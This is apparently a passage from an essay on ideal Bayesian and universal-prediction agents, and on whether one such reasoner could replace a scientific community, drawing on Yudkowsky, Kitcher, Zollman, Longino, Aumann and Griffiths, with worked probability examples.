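The players in that work still treat their own choices as separate from the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that produces the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent has to learn what it will do the same way it learns everything else. They prove that some universal predictor can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

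A preference for short programs then connects the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the world. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe the agent and 10,000 to describe everything else, but the two descriptions share 4,000 bits of code, perhaps because another copy of the same software is running nearby. A single program for the whole universe needs only about 16,000 bits, so its prior weight is about 2^4000 times what it would be if the descriptions shared nothing. The agent therefore expects systems similar to itself to behave as it does, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs.

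This could complicate experiments. When someone forced the red lamp on to find out what controlled it, the calculation treated that decision as independent of the hidden switch. An agent inside the world can't assume this, because whatever moved the switch might also have led the agent to intervene. Human experimenters often decide by flipping a coin, which breaks most links of this kind.

Self-prediction can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. Like AIXI, the new agent can expect an action to cause a disaster, but it can also take its own deviation from a certain policy as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some beliefs of this kind make the agent follow it forever. So in general, their agents converge only to behaviour that is best according to their own beliefs, which may be wrong about actions they never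 try.

The ideal agents are uncomputable and, like the game players, must all share one oracle. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical version, such as a neural network trained to predict actions and observations together, will probably lose the grain of truth. They leave open whether its predictions would then get slightly worse or fail badly. They also don't explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own program, which would change one of the things it had learned to predict.

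## One reasoner or a scientific community

Human science is the work of many people, who compete for credit, criticise each other's results and sometimes disagree for decades. An ideal Bayesian agent does all its reasoning alone, and it is not obvious how much it would lose by having no colleagues.

### Yudkowsky on science and Bayes

In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky writes that perfect Bayesians would not need a social process of science. He explains why in *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* (2008). In his account, science began as a rebellion against people who had fooled themselves for centuries by trying to work out the universe by thought alone. Its central rule is that a new theory must make a new prediction, and that experiment then decides, however reasonable the theory seemed beforehand. The rule stops people from adding angels to every theory just because they find them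 elegant.

The rule doesn't help when two theories make the same predictions. Yudkowsky's example is quantum mechanics. In the traditional account, a system can be in a combination of several states, and all but one of them disappear when someone measures it. The many-worlds interpretation omits this collapse, so every outcome happens in its own branch of the universe. Many-worlds offers no new test, so physicists who see no reason to switch to it are obeying the rules of science. Yudkowsky thinks they should switch anyway, because many-worlds is the simpler theory. He says one could compare the theories' simplicity by writing both as computer programs and counting the lines of code.

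Yudkowsky's count leaves out the bridge rule. In Solomonoff's scheme, a program has to print what one observer sees. If a collapse program needs 1,000 bits to specify the results of 1,000 evenly balanced quantum measurements, a many-worlds program needs about 1,000 bits to specify the observer's branch. The many-worlds program still doesn't need the law of collapse, but it does need a rule for how probable each branch is, so the comparison is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky suggests. He is right that an ideal Bayesian would use the prior to choose between theories with equal likelihoods, as it would between Newton's and Einstein's theories in the apple example.

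*Changing the Definition of Science*, the 2008 post in which he sketched a route from a falling apple to general relativity, also claims that human minds are so noisy that they need orders of magnitude more evidence to recover after going wrong, and that academia is slower still. He does not measure the difference. He also doubts that teaching scientists probability theory would be nearly enough to improve on modern science, because they would still have their biases.

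The same caution applies to a physical machine, which has to approximate its calculations and start from a prior that someone chose. If it might have misjudged a theory's simplicity, requiring the theory to predict results in advance is a sensible safeguard. A successful prediction can also persuade people who do not share the machine's prior.

### Dividing the work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argues that a community can do badly even if every member reasons well. Suppose the evidence gives one chemical theory a probability of 0.51 and its rival 0.49. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, nobody develops the other. A "philosopher-monarch" who could assign chemists to projects would keep some of them on each. Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that continents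 could not move, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it.

He also gives a model in which N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n of them use a method, it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed. The best number to assign to the first method is then

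n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and the methods have p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3. The formula gives 11.3, so the monarch should assign 11 chemists to the first method and 9 to the second.

| How the chemists are divided | First method | Second method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 68% |
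| The monarch decides | 11 | 9 | 70% |

In the second row, one of the chemists using the successful method wins a prize, and each is equally likely to win. Some chemists therefore leave the crowded method for one with fewer competitors, and the community does almost as well as the monarch. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, has a similar benefit. But ambition may not help if a method needs a critical mass of workers, because the first chemist to switch gains almost nothing and everyone may stay with the current method. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once might solve this.

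A Bayesian with 20 robots would be in the monarch's position. It could believe the first method is better and still assign nine robots to the second, without needing a prize or a stubborn minority. It would have to estimate p and k for each method, but so would the chemists, at least roughly.

### Can scientists share too much?

A community can also abandon a good idea because its members are too well informed. Kevin Zollman (2007) gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers think a new treatment has a probability of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively, of being better than the old one, and only the two optimists try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

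If everyone hears both results, each researcher's odds on the new treatment fall by a factor of (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9. Even the most optimistic researcher now gives it a probability of only 0.46. All four therefore use the old treatment, which they already understand, so they get no further evidence about the new one. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again. Two discouraging results in a row happen 16% of the time.

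Zollman then simulated larger groups in which the new treatment was always better. The researchers started with random probabilities, used whichever treatment seemed better, and updated on their own results and those of their contacts. A run ended when everyone had returned to the old treatment or was more than 99.99% sure of the new one. He compared three networks: a ring in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, a ring with one member connected to everybody, and a group in which everyone hears everything. Over 10,000 runs of each, the plain ring was the most reliable, while the fully connected group was the least reliable but the fastest.

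He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among networks of six, the success rate ranged from just over 80% to just under 90%, and the slowest networks took several times as long as the fastest. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round as the most reliable network. Zollman warns that the percentages depend on the payoffs he chose.

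In 2010 he extended the model to researchers who start with extreme beliefs. Their stubbornness kept the group from dropping the better option, as limited communication did, but a group with both might never agree. He concluded that a community needs diversity only for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* finds the same principle behind many other ways of improving group decisions, including slow-changing habits and errors in passing on information.

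How often this happens in real science is less clear. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) varied the model's parameters and found that less communication helps mainly on hard problems, with few researchers, small experiments and nearly equal treatments.

Later research also casts doubt on Zollman's historical example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His staining method was poor at detecting the bacteria that cause most stomach ulcers, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified decades later. Zollman blamed Palmer's influence for the delay. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language research from the decade before Palmer's study and found that scientists had already largely abandoned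 the bacterial theory. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others could not replicate their results, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that good examples of harm from too much communication are rare.

A single Bayesian has all the evidence in one place, like Zollman's fully connected group. If its initial probability that the new treatment is better were 0.5, the average of the four researchers, the two discouraging results would lower it to 0.31. But the reasoner can still try the treatment that looks worse. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients, and the new one cures 60% if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Giving the new treatment to another 100 patients would cure about four fewer of them on average. Since the trial would usually reveal which treatment was better, the reasoner could expect about 290 extra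 cures among the next 10,000 patients. It should therefore run the trial, even though it thinks the new treatment is probably worse.

A reasoner that maximizes expected value can thus do without the ignorance and stubbornness that help Zollman's researchers, but it still risks settling on the worse option. Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that even a gambler who plans perfectly may end up playing the worse of two slot machines forever, much as AIXI may give up on a locked door.

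### Criticism and hidden assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino gives a different reason for having many minds. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, which scientists may not notice they are making. For example, anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution interpreted chipped stones from early human sites as hunting tools, while others, who emphasised gathering by women, interpreted them as tools for preparing plants.

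Longino thinks objectivity comes from criticism by people who do not share the same assumptions. For this to work, a community needs public places for criticism, some shared standards, members who change their views in response, and a fair distribution of intellectual authority. A scientist working alone could be careful and honest but would have nobody to question assumptions that seemed too obvious to mention.

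In Bayesian terms, a background assumption affects the likelihoods. Suppose that under one assumption, a find has a probability of 0.8 if a hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by 4. Under another assumption, the probability is 0.5 either way, so the find leaves the odds unchanged. A reasoner that gives both assumptions equal weight, whether or not the hypothesis is true, would average the likelihoods to 0.65 and 0.35 and multiply the odds by only about 1.9. A single Bayesian can therefore account for the critic's point on its own, but only if its hypothesis space already includes the second assumption.

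### Do different reasoners end up agreeing?

It would matter less whether science had one reasoner or thousands if all sensible reasoners eventually reached the same conclusions. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two reasoners see the same data and give zero probability to exactly the same events, each should be certain that their predictions will converge, even those about the whole infinite future.

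Imagine two geologists with a large crate from the southern quarry, where 40% of stones have fossils, compared with 10% in the north. One starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the south, and the other at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the north. Each stone supplies an average of

0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.45 bits

for the southern quarry. After about 44 stones, the second geologist will typically be as confident of the south as the first was at the start. A third geologist, who gave the southern quarry a probability of zero, will never join them.

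The theorem sets no general time limit for agreement, and it doesn't guarantee that the reasoners will agree on the truth. If both leave out the true hypothesis, they can agree on a wrong one. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a related result for reasoners who have the same prior but different evidence. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. A community of ideal Bayesians who shared one prior and pooled their evidence would reach the same conclusions as a single member who had all of that evidence.

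A reasoner with a single prior can overlook a theory that scientists with different priors would consider. Suppose each of ten scientists has an even chance of overlooking the true theory. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024. A single reasoner with the same even chance would miss it half the time, and so would ten copies of that reasoner, because they would share the same prior.

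A Bayesian can also average ten different priors into one. The average gives every hypothesis at least a tenth of the weight that any of the ten gives it, so its total penalty for bad predictions exceeds that of the best of the ten by at most log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. In theory, then, one reasoner can be as open-minded as a community. It is hard to find priors that really differ, though, because one group of designers might build the same oversight, or a similar choice of universal machine, into all of them. People get some of this variety from their different educations and experiences, but they also share blind spots, as Darwin, Galton and Weismann did over heredity.

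### Which human limits would a machine share?

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths attributes much of what is distinctive about human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. A machine would share these limits to different degrees.

People have to learn everything in less than a million hours, so they need good inductive biases. Machines can often get more data instead. Griffiths points out that the language model GPT-3 trained on as many words as a person could speak in 5,000 years. But a machine can't get more data where little exists, as in cosmology, and Yudkowsky's reasoner has only three frames.

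The limit on computation also applies to machines, though it is looser for them. Computers have shown that every position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and they can look up the shortest solutions in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a booklet. A machine searching for laws of physics could not store a table of all the possibilities, so it too would need compact methods and reusable concepts.

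People and machines differ most in how they communicate. People cannot copy what they know into another brain, and Griffiths sees language, teaching and scientific journals as ways around this. Machines can copy data and the results of learning directly. Distance still causes delays, since light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, in which time an ordinary processor can perform 200 million steps. The parts of a very large machine would therefore have to do some of their work separately. Its designers could also choose how often the parts shared results, and might sometimes prevent sharing for the reason Zollman gives.

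Griffiths also describes how a community could carry out Bayesian inference even though each member believes only one hypothesis. Suppose 80 geologists believe a crate is northern and 20 believe it is southern. They then find a fossil that had a probability of 0.1 under the northern hypothesis and 0.4 under the southern one. If students choose teachers in proportion to how well each teacher's hypothesis predicted the fossil, the two camps attract students in the ratio 80 × 0.1 = 8 to 20 × 0.4 = 8. About half of the next generation will therefore believe each hypothesis, which matches the posterior probability of 0.5.

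Computer scientists call this method a particle filter. Its weakness is that small groups lose improbable hypotheses. If a theory has a posterior probability of 0.1%, a community of 100 will have no supporters of it about 90% of the time, and people who copy their teachers cannot bring it back. A machine could keep millions of hypotheses, or calculate the exact posterior when there are few enough of them.

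### Language-model agents

Language-model agents have already run small investigations on their own, such as looking for altered laws in simulated rooms. Their results don't test an ideal Bayesian, because the agents have no explicit prior over theories and nobody can calculate the posterior they should have reached. When an agent fails, its designers cannot easily tell whether it never considered the right hypothesis, weighed the evidence badly or ran the wrong experiment. A success would not show that one reasoner can do without a community either, since the agents learned from text that many scientists wrote.
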